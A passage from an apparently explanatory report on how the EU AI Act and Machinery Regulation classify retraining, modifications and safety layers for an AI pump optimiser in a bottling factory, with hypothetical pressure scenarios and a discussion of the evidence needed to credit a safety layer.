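| Engineers raise the cut-off to 11.5 bar | The peak rises to 12.5 bar | Yes |
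| The pump stops over 6 seconds, to avoid shaking the pipes | The peak rises to 13 bar | Yes |
| The AI gets control of an outlet valve | Closing the valve may raise the pressure faster than 0.5 bar per second | Yes |
| The bottling factory starts to cool a reactor with the same water | Low flow becomes dangerous | Yes, although the AI and the cut-off are the same |

Retraining is the least serious of these changes only if 0.5 bar per second is a physical limit of the pump and not just the fastest pressure rise that the old program caused.

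The AI Act's rules on substantial modification make the legal status of retraining fairly clear. Under the 2024 text, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

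If the optimiser were high-risk, its supplier could use this provision to plan monthly retraining. The plan could fix the program's inputs, outputs and speed range, and require the supplier to test each new version on a year of recorded water demand. The supplier would reject any version that let the pressure exceed 9 bar more often than the originally assessed version did. Comparing each version only with last month's would let small increases add up. The factory could keep counting how often the pressure exceeds 9 bar in service, since real emergencies are too rare to reveal a bad update in time.

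The concept fits changes to the safety layer less well because it concerns changes to an AI system. Raising a conventional cut-off to 11.5 bar might not count, although it is more dangerous than most retraining. The Machinery Regulation's version covers the whole machine. A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. With the cut-off at 11.5 bar, the factory would need stronger pipes, so the change would probably qualify. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

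This definition can still miss a change in the demand rate. Suppose that after retraining, the program pushes the pressure to 10 bar every month instead of once every ten years. The expected time between bursts falls from 1,000 years to about eight. If the factory could fix this by lowering the program's target pressure, it would need no new device, so the change might not legally count as substantial. The factory could detect the problem by counting how often the cut-off acts, as a chemical plant does.

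The bottling factory's new reactor may change who is responsible for the AI system. Under the AI Act, a customer that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and since the 2026 amendment this duty expressly includes disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The factory may then have to assess a program it knows little about.

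### Evidence for crediting a safety layer

Published proposals differ in how much credit they give for limits on an optimiser's actions. The traffic group TM2.0 would rate an optimiser as low-risk if validated equipment limits its actions. Level D in TR 5469 amounts to full credit. Process engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for limits that run in a plant's ordinary control system.

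They are less precise about the evidence. TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation" for Level D but sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's draft lists system architecture and an analysis of failure modes and their effects as the key evidence for the failure test. For the pump, this would mean a diagram showing that the AI and the cut-off share no gauge, relay or power supply, and a list of what happens if the AI commands full speed, no speed, rapid changes or nothing at all. The entry for "no speed" would show the danger to the reactor, which the cut-off's certificate does not mention.

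One objection is that a safety layer can remove the benefit of the AI. TR 5469 warns that simple output limits may restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter. If engineers kept the pump below 5 bar to justify Level D, the program could store little water when electricity was cheap. Fixed limits on commands also often don't suit machines that respond with a delay, according to TR 5469, which suggests barrier functions as an alternative. Barrier functions allow more freedom but are harder to verify than a pressure switch.

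Flehmig and colleagues count an operator who can override the AI as a safety layer, which raises another objection. TR 5469 accepts human supervision as an option but warns that it sometimes fails to reduce risk and can create new risks. In its example, an automated car drives unusually slowly because of ice on the road, and the driver, who has not noticed the ice, takes over.

Social Europe warns that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude AI-supported braking. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the driver has to brake at the last moment. Taking a certified safety layer into account when classifying an AI system need not exclude the braking AI, because that AI is part of the forklift's safety layer. But the braking AI could appear harmless if a regulator counted the driver as the safety layer.
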